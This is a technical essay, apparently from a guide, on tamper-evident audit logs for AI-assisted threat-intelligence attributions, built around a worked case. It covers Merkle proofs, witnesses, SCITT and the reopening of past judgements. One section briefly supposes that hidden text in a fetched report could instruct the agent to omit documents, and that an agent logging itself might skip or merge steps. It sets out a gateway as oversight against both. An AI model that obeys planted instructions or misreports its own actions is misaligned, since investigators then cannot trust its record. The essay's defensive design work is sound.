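| 1 | 7 September, 09:13 | Agent fetches P2 |
| 2 | 7 September, 09:15 | Agent opens F |
| 3 | 7 September, 09:40 | Agent creates version 1, "likely" |
| 4 | 7 September, 14:10 | A creates version 2, "roughly even chance" |
| 5 | 7 September, 14:10 | A marks version 2 as reviewed |
| 6 | 8 September, 10:05 | B approves version 2 |
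| 7 | 8 September, 10:20 | Organisation sends version 2 to six partners |

In the tree below, `h3` is the leaf hash of entry 3, and `h23` is the node that combines `h2` and `h3`.

```
                 root
         ┌─────────┴─────────┐
       h0123               h4567
    ┌────┴────┐         ┌────┴────┐
   h01       h23       h45       h67
  ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
  h0  h1    h2  h3    h4  h5    h6  h7
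```

Suppose an investigator saved the root on 8 September and now wants to know whether the log really contained the agent's "likely". The organisation supplies entry 3 and three hashes: `h2`, `h01` and `h4567`. This is an inclusion proof, and the investigator checks it in four steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get `h3`.
2. Combine `h2` and `h3` to get `h23`.
3. Combine `h01` and `h23` to get `h0123`.
4. Combine `h0123` and `h4567` to get the root.

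If the result matches the saved root, entry 3 was in the log with exactly that wording. To pass this check after changing "likely", the organisation would have to find different hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible. The investigator doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with a million entries needs at most

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

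hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, less than a short email.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to only one version of the log, so the investigator also needs a consistency proof. This shows that today's log contains everything in the earlier version, in the same order.

On the evening of 7 September, the C-17 log had six entries, and its root combined `h0123` and `h45`. By the following evening it had eight. A partner who saved both roots receives the hashes `h0123`, `h45` and `h67`. The partner combines the first two to recompute the old root, then combines `h45` with `h67`, and `h0123` with the result, to recompute the new one. If both match the saved roots, the first six entries are the same in both versions. For a log of *n* entries, Laurie and colleagues put the maximum at $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

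The partner should save the signed tree head rather than the root alone. The signed tree head contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the log operator's signature, which prevents the organisation from later denying that it issued the tree head.

A saved head makes the manager's false entry easy to detect. If the manager inserts it between entries 3 and 4, every later entry moves and the root changes, so the organisation can't produce a valid consistency proof. If the manager instead adds it at the end with the time "7 September, 15:00", the proof is valid, but the entry's position shows that it entered the log after the partner's last head. That is a good reason to ask why A's visit to P1 took six weeks to reach the log, but it doesn't prove fraud, because an honest late entry would be in the same place.

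These methods detect tampering only if someone saves the heads and checks them. Crosby and Wallach explain that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that an entry will never be audited. They recommend that whoever submits an entry pass the new root to auditors immediately.

An insider can also rewrite an entry before the next head reaches somebody outside. If the organisation sends that head at midnight, the insider has almost ten hours to rewrite A's edit of 14:10. Sending heads more often shortens this time. A mailing-list post by May (1994) quotes the operators of a planned time-stamping service, who already intended to close their trees at intervals of less than a minute and make the roots widely available.

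A failed proof shows that something changed, but not what. If the organisation has a second copy of the log, software can compare the two trees from the top and follow the branch that differs. This finds a single changed entry among a million in about 20 steps. Without a second copy, the original wording may be permanently lost.

### Witnesses

An organisation could also create a split view by showing investigators a log in which A opens P1 and showing the partners another in which A doesn't. Each log only ever grows, so each passes its consistency checks.

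Laurie and colleagues rely on the log's users to compare signed heads with one another. Two conflicting signed heads are cryptographic proof that the log misbehaved. But the investigators and the partners may not know about each other, so they may never compare heads.

Witnesses make consistency checks routine. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes a witness as an entity that signs a log's latest head only after checking that it is consistent with the heads it signed before. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets readers require signatures from several witnesses (a quorum) before trusting a proof.

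Suppose C-17's partners and the investigators use the same list of five witnesses, and each group requires three signatures. Any two sets of three witnesses out of five have at least one in common, and an honest witness in both sets would refuse to sign the second version. In general, two quorums of size *q* from a list of *n* share at least

$$2q - n$$

witnesses. If readers required four signatures out of five, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, so a split view would fail even if two of the five were dishonest. The calculation depends on a shared list. If the partners trusted three security firms and the investigators trusted three universities, the organisation could show a different log to each group.

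A witness's first signature is also weaker than its later ones, because the witness has no earlier head to compare with the new one. If the first witness joined on 8 September, its signature would not be evidence of what happened to the log on 7 September.

The six partners are obvious witnesses for C-17, since they already have an interest in the result. They would receive a root and the number of entries, but none of the content. They could still infer a little from the number, because a log that grows by 30,000 entries overnight suggests a major investigation. The organisation could make the number harder to interpret by putting several teams' entries in one log. A small team that can't run any of this could email the latest root and entry count to two outside partners each day, which provides most of the benefit.

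### SCITT

Certificate Transparency covers only website certificates. The IETF's SCITT group (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is standardising a more general design. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it mainly for software, where a buyer may want to know who built and tested a product, but the design can also be used for other kinds of statement. For C-17, it would work as follows.

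1. The organisation signs a statement that contains the judgement, with the identifier J-C17-01 as its subject.
2. It submits the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its own registration rules.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is there.
4. The organisation sends the statement and the receipt to the partners, who can check both without contacting the service.

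The sample receipt in the standard contains an inclusion proof for a tree with eight entries, so the proof has three hashes, like the one for the agent's "likely".

The service must also record its registration rules in the log. This helps with the OpenCTI problem, where an investigator could see only the current workflow. If the rules required two reviewers in September and one in October, the log would still contain both versions.

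A service can remove entries from an append-only log in one notable case. If somebody steals the key that the service uses to sign receipts, the service can roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. A partner might then hold a genuine C-17 receipt for an entry that the service has removed, so partners should keep the signed statement as well.

The work is only partly finished. The architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a status page, shows where the rest stood in late November:

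- The standard interface for communicating with a transparency service had gone to the editors for publication.
- The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December.
- A second receipt format had just become a draft of the working group.

The page also lists 39 related documents, about half of which concern AI. They include proposals for receipts for agents' actions, records of AI refusals and lists of the material in an agent's prompt. Almost all are drafts by individuals, which anyone can submit and the IETF has not endorsed. One contains only a notice that its author has abandoned the idea. An organisation that builds on one of these drafts now should expect it to change or disappear.

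### An audit trail for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies hash chains to the systems around a language model and describes a three-layer architecture.

The capture layer produces the entries. It records technical events, such as a new version or a changed prompt template, through small programs attached to the training, deployment and operation of a model. People use a separate tool to record their decisions as approvals, waivers of a normal control, or attestations that something is true. Each decision includes its owner, the reason and the model or deployment it applies to. For C-17, the agent's run and B's approval would therefore appear in the same sequence.

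The store layer keeps the entries in order, and each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The use layer lets an auditor check the chain, find the entries for one model, and compare versions.

The researchers also wrote a small Python library to show that the design can work. It records training runs, datasets, approvals and requests sent to a deployed model, and writes everything to one file. A checking function recomputes the hashes and reports the first mismatch.

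The paper tests much less than its title might suggest. It describes two imagined incidents, one with a bank's mortgage chatbot and one with software that drafts doctors' notes, and explains which log entries would help an investigator. It calls the library's overhead "modest" but does not measure how much the library slows a system down. It also does not test the log against attacks or with auditors, and it leaves studies of how people use such records to future work. The paper is good evidence that a team can add this kind of logging with little code, but it gives no evidence that the logging improves investigations.

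Replaying the chain is not enough to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, contrary to what Ojewale and colleagues claim. If somebody deletes the last two C-17 entries, B's approval and the release to the partners, the other six still contain the right hashes and the check succeeds. The library's chain also starts from a fixed word, "GENESIS", and uses no secret key, so an insider could change "likely" in entry 3 and recompute the hashes from there on, and the check would still succeed.

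The hash check detects edits by someone who forgets to update the hashes. To detect a more careful insider, the auditor needs the last hash or the number of entries from a source outside the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the log with signatures and outside time-stamping services. Outside time-stamping should be compulsory for any judgement that accuses a named group.

### Why the agent can't keep its own log

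If the C-17 agent has to record each step itself with a "write to log" tool, the log may be incomplete. The agent might fail to log a step or summarise four searches as one, and hidden text in P2 could instruct it to leave out a document. The hash chain would not reveal these gaps, because it only shows whether entries changed after the agent wrote them.

The organisation should route all of the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate program that forwards requests to the model and the tools. The gateway writes an entry before it forwards a request and another when the answer arrives. If a request entry has no matching answer entry, an investigator can see that something failed in between.

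This works only if the agent has no other route to the network and no password for the log. Someone other than the agent's developers should run the gateway, because otherwise one person could change both the agent and its log.

The organisation has to decide whether the gateway should block requests when the log is unavailable. If it blocks them all, a full disk can stop an urgent investigation, but if it lets them through, an attacker can fill the disk to act unobserved. For C-17, which names an attacker, it is better to block requests. For a routine list of domains, the gateway could let requests through and afterwards record how long the log was unavailable.

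### False, late and missing entries

Even a perfectly protected log proves only that certain text entered it in a certain order. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registering a statement proves who made it but not that it is accurate. They also note that statements may be logged in a different order from the one in which they were issued, and that issuers can choose not to register some statements at all.

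The entry "A opened P1" would be false if a browser had loaded the page in a background tab that A never looked at. Neither the hash made of the entry on 7 September nor A's signature would correct that error.

An entry's timestamp can be wrong because it comes from the computer's clock or from whatever somebody typed. Heads stored outside the log limit when the entry could have been added. If an entry is absent under the 7 September head but present under the 8 September head, it was added between the two, though the event it records could have happened earlier.

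Missing entries are the hardest to detect, because a hash can only protect text that exists. Numbering the requests can reveal a gap. If the gateway numbers the agent's thirty requests and the log skips from 16 to 18, request 17 is missing. Losing the last few entries would leave no visible gap, so the gateway should also write a closing entry with the total. But a request that never went through the gateway has no number, so the sequence still looks complete.

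To find those requests, the organisation has to compare its log with records that somebody else keeps. This is known as reconciliation.

| Entries in the C-17 log | Independent record | Possible reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | The provider's usage records or bill | A request bypassed the gateway, or the software retried after a timeout |
| Pages that the agent fetched | The firewall's records | The agent used a tool that the gateway doesn't cover |
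| A's review and B's approval | The login system's records | Somebody used an open session on A's laptop |
| Release to six partners | The partners' own copies | A partner received version 1 |

Suppose the provider recorded thirty-one requests on 7 September, but the log contains only thirty. Software can match the response identifiers and find the extra request at 09:31, nine minutes before the draft. That request may be a harmless retry, or it may be the one in which somebody told the model to name group G.

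Matching totals are weaker evidence than matching identifiers, because one missing request and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged. Both records can also miss the same event. If an analyst pasted P1 into a chatbot through a personal account, neither the gateway nor the organisation's provider would have a record of it.

Certificate Transparency offers a stronger form of reconciliation. When a log accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who holds one can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Laurie and colleagues treat a failure to supply that proof as evidence against the log. A model provider could similarly sign a receipt for each response. If an investigator had thirty-one receipts but the organisation's log had only thirty entries, the organisation couldn't dismiss the difference as a billing error.

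Recipients can also require that everything they receive be logged. Browsers can refuse certificates that are not in a log, and partners could similarly refuse any judgement without a receipt. The organisation would then have to register everything it wanted partners to use. This rule wouldn't cover a document that the agent opened and ignored.

### Secrecy and deletion

The C-17 log refers to a customer's incident file, which is secret, and to people whose personal data the organisation may have to delete. A log that never loses anything seems to conflict with both duties. The usual solution is to log a hash of the content and keep the content itself elsewhere. For each prompt, document or comment, the software should take these steps:

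1. Generate 32 random bytes, called a salt, and compute SHA-256(salt $\|$ content).
2. Write the result to the log with the event, the time and the account.
3. Encrypt the content and its salt with a key that protects nothing else, and store them outside the log.
4. When the organisation has to delete the content, destroy the key and log who authorised this and why.

The salt stops anyone who obtains the log from working out A's chosen likelihood by comparing its hash with the hashes of the seven standard terms. Without a salt, long documents would also be vulnerable if they were public. An attacker could hash every published threat report and find out which ones the organisation had read, revealing the pattern of interest that the specialists worried about after the CIA breach. The library by Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of requests and responses, so a short or predictable request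 would be open to the same attack unless the library added a salt.

SCITT also lets an issuer register the hash of a large or sensitive document instead of the document itself. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who combines the log with other stored data might still work out the order in which people built, signed and uploaded things. For C-17, the times alone could reveal that the organisation began investigating on 7 September, even if the content were secret.

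Destroying every copy of a key makes all the data encrypted with it unreadable at once, including copies in backups and on write-once storage. This is much more reliable than hunting for files, but it has no effect on unencrypted copies, such as a prompt the model provider may have stored or an incident file an analyst may have saved to a laptop. *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) explores self-destructing data because online services copy and archive personal information that its owner can no longer control.

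Log entries can contain personal data, such as a reviewer's name. The organisation can log "Reviewer 14" instead, keep a separate register that links the number to the name, and delete that line of the register when it has to. The law that applies determines whether an organisation can meet a legal duty to delete by destroying an encryption key, or by deleting the data but keeping its hash. The organisation should settle this before it needs to delete anything.

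Crosby and Wallach offer another method, which removes old entries from the log itself. Each entry has attributes, such as "keep" or "may delete after five years". Each node of the tree holds a summary of the attributes below it, and the node's hash covers that summary. When the operator deletes a branch, an auditor can confirm from the node that no entry in it had the "keep" attribute. This proves that the operator followed the rule, if the entries had the right attributes to begin with.

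#### What an auditor loses

After the organisation destroys the encryption key for a prompt, an auditor can still see when the agent sent the request, which model answered and where the entry falls in the sequence, but can't see what the agent read. In the C-17 case, nobody could then check whether P1 supported the claim about the malware, look for hidden instructions in P2 or replay the prompt.

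If the organisation destroyed the salt together with the prompt, the auditor also can't authenticate a copy that turns up later, such as one that a former employee says is the original. With the salt, the auditor could hash the copy and compare the result with the log. But anyone who had the salt and the log could test guesses about the deleted text. Keeping the salt may be acceptable for a prompt of 60,000 words, because guessing the whole text is unrealistic. It would defeat the purpose of deleting a one-word likelihood or a person's name, which are much easier to guess.

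An organisation could also use deletion to hide a mistake. If it destroyed the key to A's comments two days after the publisher withdrew P1, the log would show the date, the reason and who authorised it, but no one could read the comments. The software should refuse to destroy keys while anyone is investigating the judgement, unless the law requires their destruction, and should never let A or B authorise the destruction of their own records.

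## Revisiting a past judgement

The publisher of report P1 withdrew it on 20 October, six weeks after the organisation told its partners that group G might be behind C-17. Somebody now has to reopen that judgement, which means re-examining it using its record and deciding whether to keep, change or withdraw it.

### What can reopen a judgement

| Trigger | Example | Judgements to look up | First thing to establish |
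|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A partner finds the C-17 malware for sale on a criminal forum | Those about the same intrusion or malware | Whether the evidence changes the likelihood |
| Withdrawn source | P1's publisher retracts it | Those that cite P1, and any that depend on them | What the publisher retracted, and what else supports the claim |
| Defect in a model or prompt | A snapshot confuses two attack techniques | Those written by that snapshot or with that prompt | Whether the defect could have affected the conclusion |
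| Known outcome | Police find the stolen files on G's server | Those that the outcome settles | What likelihood the organisation stated |

Reviewers can tell whether a judgement was true only once the outcome is known. The log should record why each judgement was reopened, because judgements reopened for different reasons have very different error rates.

### When a fact held and when somebody recorded it

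Suppose the author of the C-17 malware started selling it to other groups on 1 June. A newspaper reported the sales on 15 September, and an analyst entered them in the organisation's database on 21 October. If the database stored only the first date, B would seem to have ignored the sales when approving C-17 on 8 September. If it stored only the last date, a reader might think G had the malware to itself until October.

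The database therefore needs to record both when the fact was true and when somebody entered it. The publication date is useful too. If the newspaper had published the article on 1 September, the agent could have found it, and an investigator would want to know why the agent's search missed it.

STIX has separate fields for these times. A campaign's `first_seen` and `last_seen` give when the activity was seen, while `created` and `modified` give when the object was created and last changed. The creator may update `first_seen` when an earlier sighting turns up, so a June date in today's version doesn't show that anyone knew in September about the June activity. OASIS also lets creators choose the time they consider most appropriate for `created` and `modified`. To establish what the organisation knew on a given day, an investigator should use the order of the log entries, which hashes saved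 by outsiders can confirm.

### Wrong is not the same as unreasonable

A judgement was reasonable if the evidence its authors had, or could have found with effort proportionate to the stakes, supported the likelihood they stated. The outcome is irrelevant by this definition, since even a careless judgement can turn out right. If "likely" means 70 per cent, three in ten such judgements should turn out wrong. An organisation that punishes each one will teach its analysts to write "roughly even chance" even when the evidence supports a more confident judgement.

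These fields help to decide whether a judgement was reasonable.

| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Sources and capture dates | Which evidence the authors had |
| What the agent and reviewers opened | Whether anyone read it |
| Passage pointers | Whether the text supported the claim |
| Alternatives considered | Whether anyone looked for another explanation |
| Likelihood, confidence and reasons for edits | Whether the wording matched the evidence |
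| Review state, with the rules then in force | Whether somebody skipped a required check, and why |

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. One remedy is to hide the outcome and all later entries, give the September record to several analysts who haven't heard about the case, and ask each for a likelihood. If they answer between 40 and 60 per cent, "roughly even chance" was probably reasonable. This is hard to do for a famous case, because few analysts won't have heard about it.

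### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and visitors couldn't print their tickets. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a post on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research blog, describes the confusion that followed. Intezer, an Israeli company, announced links to Chinese groups. Microsoft's security team said that the malware used a particular exploit, then retracted the claim a couple of days later. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, did not name a culprit and suggested that the mixture of code overlaps might be a false flag.

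Kaspersky's evidence looked much better. Programs built with Microsoft's development tools contain a Rich header, a block of data that lists the tools and versions used. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean, and matched no other file that Kaspersky knew of.

The researchers then compared the header with the program itself. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, but the code contained a start-up routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Securelist concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus file. Another sample, apparently compiled in a hurry after the attack had begun, had a genuine header.

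The file had not changed, but somebody overturned the attribution to Lazarus by checking one part of it against another. If an agent had used a similarity tool on this file, it should have recorded "header identical to Lazarus samples" rather than "made by Lazarus", because the second wording would have hidden the inference that failed.

Before that check, an analyst in a hurry might have been justified in calling Lazarus the "likely" attacker, but not the "almost certain" one, because there was already evidence that Lazarus was not responsible. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123", and the North Korean leader's sister attended the ceremony.

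It is unclear whether Kaspersky ever blamed Lazarus. Its press release, as reposted by IT Voice, describes a "preliminary conclusion" that this was another Lazarus operation. The Securelist post on the header says the match, found on 13 February, felt like a false flag from the beginning, so the researchers drew no connection. People at the company may have held different views. Dated versions of the judgement would show this far better than accounts written afterwards.

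On 8 March, Kaspersky presented findings that cleared Lazarus. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) pointed out that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution an open question, although some of the methods resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018) reported that US intelligence sources had already blamed Russian military spies, and in October 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

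Rascagneres and Lee concluded in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* that the technical evidence was contradictory and that analysts should question any attribution based only on software. Their warning also applies to C-17.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. According to *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), he claimed to have managed part of the project. The DIA published close to a hundred of his reports to other US agencies until September 2001, when he stopped providing new information. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons relied heavily on his claims, and Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, repeated them to the United Nations in February 2003.

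The CIA had never spoken to him, and the German service refused to hand over the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents. When the CIA gained access to him in March 2004, his descriptions did not match the layout of the sites. The CIA and DIA decided he was a fabricator and warned the whole intelligence community.

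By some accounts, a foreign official warned as early as autumn 2002 that the source might be a fabricator. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said in a 2005 statement that somebody should have put this warning in a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reporting. He also said he did not remember a January 2003 meeting at which a division chief reportedly told him of the doubts. He said his calendar had no entry for it and nobody had given him the warning in writing. McLaughlin had an obvious interest in giving this account, but it is hard to check because nobody logged the objection against the reports.

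A second failure is even more relevant to record-keeping. Another Iraqi source had given a report that seemed to corroborate Curveball. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. His claim was back in finished intelligence by July, and it later appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. The agencies also had no system for finding which of their products relied on a given source.

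An AI agent would be at least as likely to make this mistake. If it retrieved the report without the notice from an archive, its prompt would contain no warning that the source was a fabricator. The software should therefore attach the notice to the stored report, so that retrieving the report always retrieves the notice too.

The October 2002 estimate was probably not just unlucky. In December 2000 analysts wrote that they could not confirm Curveball's claims, but the 2002 estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Curveball had said nothing new for a year, and the few sources that seemed to support him had contributed one report each. Analysts had also set aside satellite images that showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used. A version history showing confidence rising this far on so little new evidence would have been a good reason to reopen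 the judgement before the war.

### The reopening procedure

If partners may be relying on the judgement, the organisation should first tell them that it is under review. Someone who neither wrote, reviewed nor approved it should then take these steps:

1. **Restore what was known.** Collect the sources, prompts, responses, edits and workflow rules as they stood on the date of the decision, and leave out anything recorded later.
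2. **Trace the claim.** Follow each reason to its passages, mark the ones that the trigger affects, and check whether the others have evidence of their own.
3. **Compare the versions.** Set the agent's draft beside each human edit and its reason, to find out who introduced a mistake or had already corrected it.
4. **Replay, if it would help.** The snapshot may no longer exist, and its answers can vary, so the procedure shouldn't depend on this step.
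5. **Decide.** Settle what the organisation should say now, and separately whether the original judgement was reasonable.
6. **Append the correction.** Add a new version with the trigger, the reasons and a link to the old one.
7. **Notify the recipients.** Tell everyone who received the old version what has changed and what to do about it.

### Correcting copies in STIX

All versions of a STIX object share an `id`, and the one with the latest `modified` time is current. Only the creator may issue a new version or revoke the object. If one of the six partners noticed P1's withdrawal first, it could not correct the organisation's attribution, but it could attach an Opinion or a Note, or publish its own object with a `derived-from` relationship to the original.

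OASIS's *STIX Best Practices Guide Version 1.0.0* (2022) advises even an object's creator against issuing a new version when the change is "material", meaning that it alters what the object says. Lowering the confidence that G ran C-17 seems to be an acceptable update. Replacing G with another group makes a different claim, so the organisation should create a new object and revoke the old one.

Revocation means the creator no longer considers the object valid. It is permanent and, according to *3.4 Versioning*, a copy of part of the STIX 2.0 text, covers every past version. An analyst can, however, return a judgement from the organisation's own "withdrawn" state to draft. If the organisation revoked the C-17 object in October and found new evidence against G in December, it would need a new object with a new `id`. It is therefore better to attach a Note during the review and revoke only when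 the organisation has finished with the claim.

Even a correct revocation may not change a partner's copy. The STIX text does not specify how software should handle revoked data, so one product might hide the attribution while another still displays it. The best practices guide recommends that recipients delete every version of a revoked object, though it says this may be impossible for those who keep a full history. Partners who acted on the C-17 attribution should keep it, marked as revoked, as evidence of what they acted on.

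Copies also spread beyond the original recipients. In June 2016, a participant on the OASIS mailing list objected to a draft rule that would have made producers track every version of an object and everyone they had shared it with, which he thought "would never work in practice". A partner who passes on the C-17 object unchanged must keep its `id`, so a later correction will match that copy if it arrives. If the partner edits the object before republishing it, they must assign a new `id` and the organisation's correction will not match, and neither kind of correction can update a copy in a PDF.

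The organisation knows its six direct recipients. Its notice to them should contain the identifier, the old and new wording, the reason for the change and any action to take. It should also ask them to forward the notice and to confirm that they have corrected their copies.

### How the C-17 case ended

P1's publisher explained that it had wrongly linked a malware sample to group G. B's deputy withdrew version 2 that morning and told the partners not to rely on it for now. D, an analyst who had not worked on C-17, reopened the judgement.

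D started with the stored copies from September. Paragraph 6 of P1 stated that G used the malware, and nothing in the report suggested any doubt. Without that paragraph, the malware no longer pointed to G. The domain registrations still did, because P2's publisher had collected its own records of G's domains, a fact nobody had checked in September.

The edit history showed that A had already lowered the agent's 70 per cent to 50 because of doubts about the malware, so D could not simply lower A's figure again.

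Odds make this easier to see. Suppose 40 groups could have run C-17 and all were equally likely at first, so the odds on G were 1 to 39. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if G was responsible than if another group was. The record contains only the percentages, but suppose A and D agree on a factor of 13 for the domains. The agent's figure then implies a factor of 7 for the malware, and A's implies a factor of 3.

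$$\text{Agent: } \tfrac{1}{39} \times 13 \times 7 = \tfrac{7}{3} \;\Rightarrow\; 70\%$$

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{1}{39} \times 13 \times 3 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 50\%$$

$$\text{D: } \tfrac{1}{39} \times 13 = \tfrac{1}{3} \;\Rightarrow\; 25\%$$

Without the malware, the likelihood is 25 per cent, or "unlikely". If D had started from A's even odds and divided by the agent's factor of 7, the result would have been 12.5 per cent, because D would have removed weight that A had already removed.

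Even 25 per cent may be too high. Multiplying the factors assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, but a group that copied G's malware might well have copied its domain registrations too. And if P2 had taken its evidence from P1, only the starting figure of 2.5 per cent would have remained. "Almost no chance" would then have misled the partners into thinking that evidence had cleared G, so the organisation should have said that it did not know who was responsible.

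D also ran the original prompt without paragraph 6 twenty times, and fourteen of the responses contained "unlikely". The agent had probably relied on P1, but this did not help establish who ran C-17.

Finally, D assessed the September decision. The evidence available then supported "roughly even chance", so the conclusion was reasonable. A's review was not good enough, because A had approved the evidence for an accusation against a named group without opening either public report. But paragraph 6 would have looked sound to A too, so reading it would not have prevented the mistake. D recorded both findings.

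| Time (UTC) | New log entry |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 10:40 | B's deputy withdraws version 2. Trigger: withdrawn source. Partners receive an interim notice. |
| 20 October, 11:15 | D returns the judgement to draft |
| 21 October, 15:30 | D creates version 3: "unlikely", low confidence |
| 22 October, 09:20 | Another analyst reviews version 3 after opening P1, P2 and F |
| 22 October, 11:00 | B's deputy approves version 3 for the six partners |
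| 22 October, 11:10 | The organisation sends version 3 and the reason for the change |
| 26 October, 16:00 | All six partners have replied |

Five partners confirmed that they had updated their copies. The sixth had pasted the attribution into a paper for its board, so somebody there had to correct it by hand.

### Searching by model version

Suppose the organisation discovers in November that the 1 August snapshot often confuses malicious attachments with malicious links. The organisation can narrow the search in three steps.

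| Search | Field | Judgements found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the faulty snapshot | Model | 1,200 |
| Of those, about the affected technique | Judgement and passage pointers | 90 |
| Of those, shared with outsiders | Recipients | 25 |

If each judgement takes 20 minutes to check, checking all 1,200 would take 400 hours. The 25 shared ones would take a little over eight hours and should come first, followed by the other 65. The C-17 attribution is among the 1,200, but it isn't one of these 90 because it doesn't depend on how the emails delivered the malware.

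The second search is the weak one because it relies partly on labels that the faulty model wrote. An analyst has to search for both technique names, and would still miss any judgement in which the model left the technique out. A random sample of the remaining 1,110 judgements is therefore worth checking. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), or some 33 more faulty judgements.

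Suppose the agent's draft was wrong in 10 of the 25 shared judgements, and reviewers corrected 4 of those 10 before release. The organisation then has 6 corrections to send, plus any for judgements that depended on those 6. Without the earlier versions, it could not tell how often the model had made the mistake. If the records contained only the alias `example-model`, it would also have to guess from the dates which judgements came from the faulty snapshot.

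### Scoring past judgements

Once an organisation knows the outcomes of enough judgements, it can measure calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match how often claims turn out true. About 70 per cent of the claims given a 70 per cent probability should be true. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well analysts tell true claims from false ones.

| Judgement | Agent | After review | Outcome | Agent's score | Reviewed score |
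|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | False | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | True | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | True | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | False | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Lower scores are better, so review helped overall, although it made the third judgement slightly worse. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. An analyst who wrote "50 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated here, because half the claims were true, but would score 0.25 and wouldn't help readers distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

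Error rates by model version help an organisation decide whether to adopt a new snapshot. Suppose checks find errors in 60 of 400 judgements by the August snapshot (15 per cent) and in 30 of 300 by its successor (10 per cent). The statistical significance of this difference is borderline. The newer judgements have also had less time for contrary evidence to appear, so the organisation should compare both groups at the same age, such as 90 days after each judgement's release. It should also compare similar cases, because a snapshot that mostly extracted domains will seem more accurate than one that mostly attributed intrusions.

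The same records can be used to measure how often the organisation later reverses judgements at each review state. If it reverses 12 of 80 urgent releases that skipped review and 24 of 600 reviewed ones, the rates are 15 and 4 per cent. Review may well have prevented some mistakes, but urgent cases are harder, which could also raise their reversal rate. A reversal doesn't always correct an error, since the first judgement may have been right.

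### The bias from reopening only contested judgements

Most organisations reopen a judgement because somebody has complained or a source has failed, so the judgements they revisit are not typical. They will hear more about false accusations than about missed attackers, because a falsely accused group may object, while a guilty group that was overlooked has reason to stay quiet.

Suppose an organisation has released 1,000 judgements and reopened the 50 that people contested, of which 20 were wrong. The 40 per cent error rate among the reopened judgements would be far too high an estimate for the whole collection. Dividing the 20 errors by all 1,000 judgements gives 2 per cent, but this assumes that every uncontested judgement was right.

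To get a fair estimate, the organisation has to reopen some uncontested judgements at random. If it checks 100 of the other 950 and finds 5 wrong, the estimated error rate for the whole collection is

$$\frac{20 + 950 \times 0.05}{1{,}000} \approx 6.8\%$$

The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 13 per cent. The calculation also requires the log to distinguish random checks from complaints.

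Random checks are less helpful for calibration, because checking a judgement doesn't always reveal whether it was right. Investigators are more likely to identify careless attackers, whose intrusions may also be easier to attribute. An agent that scores well on solved cases may therefore do much worse on the rest. The organisation should publish the number of unresolved judgements next to the score.
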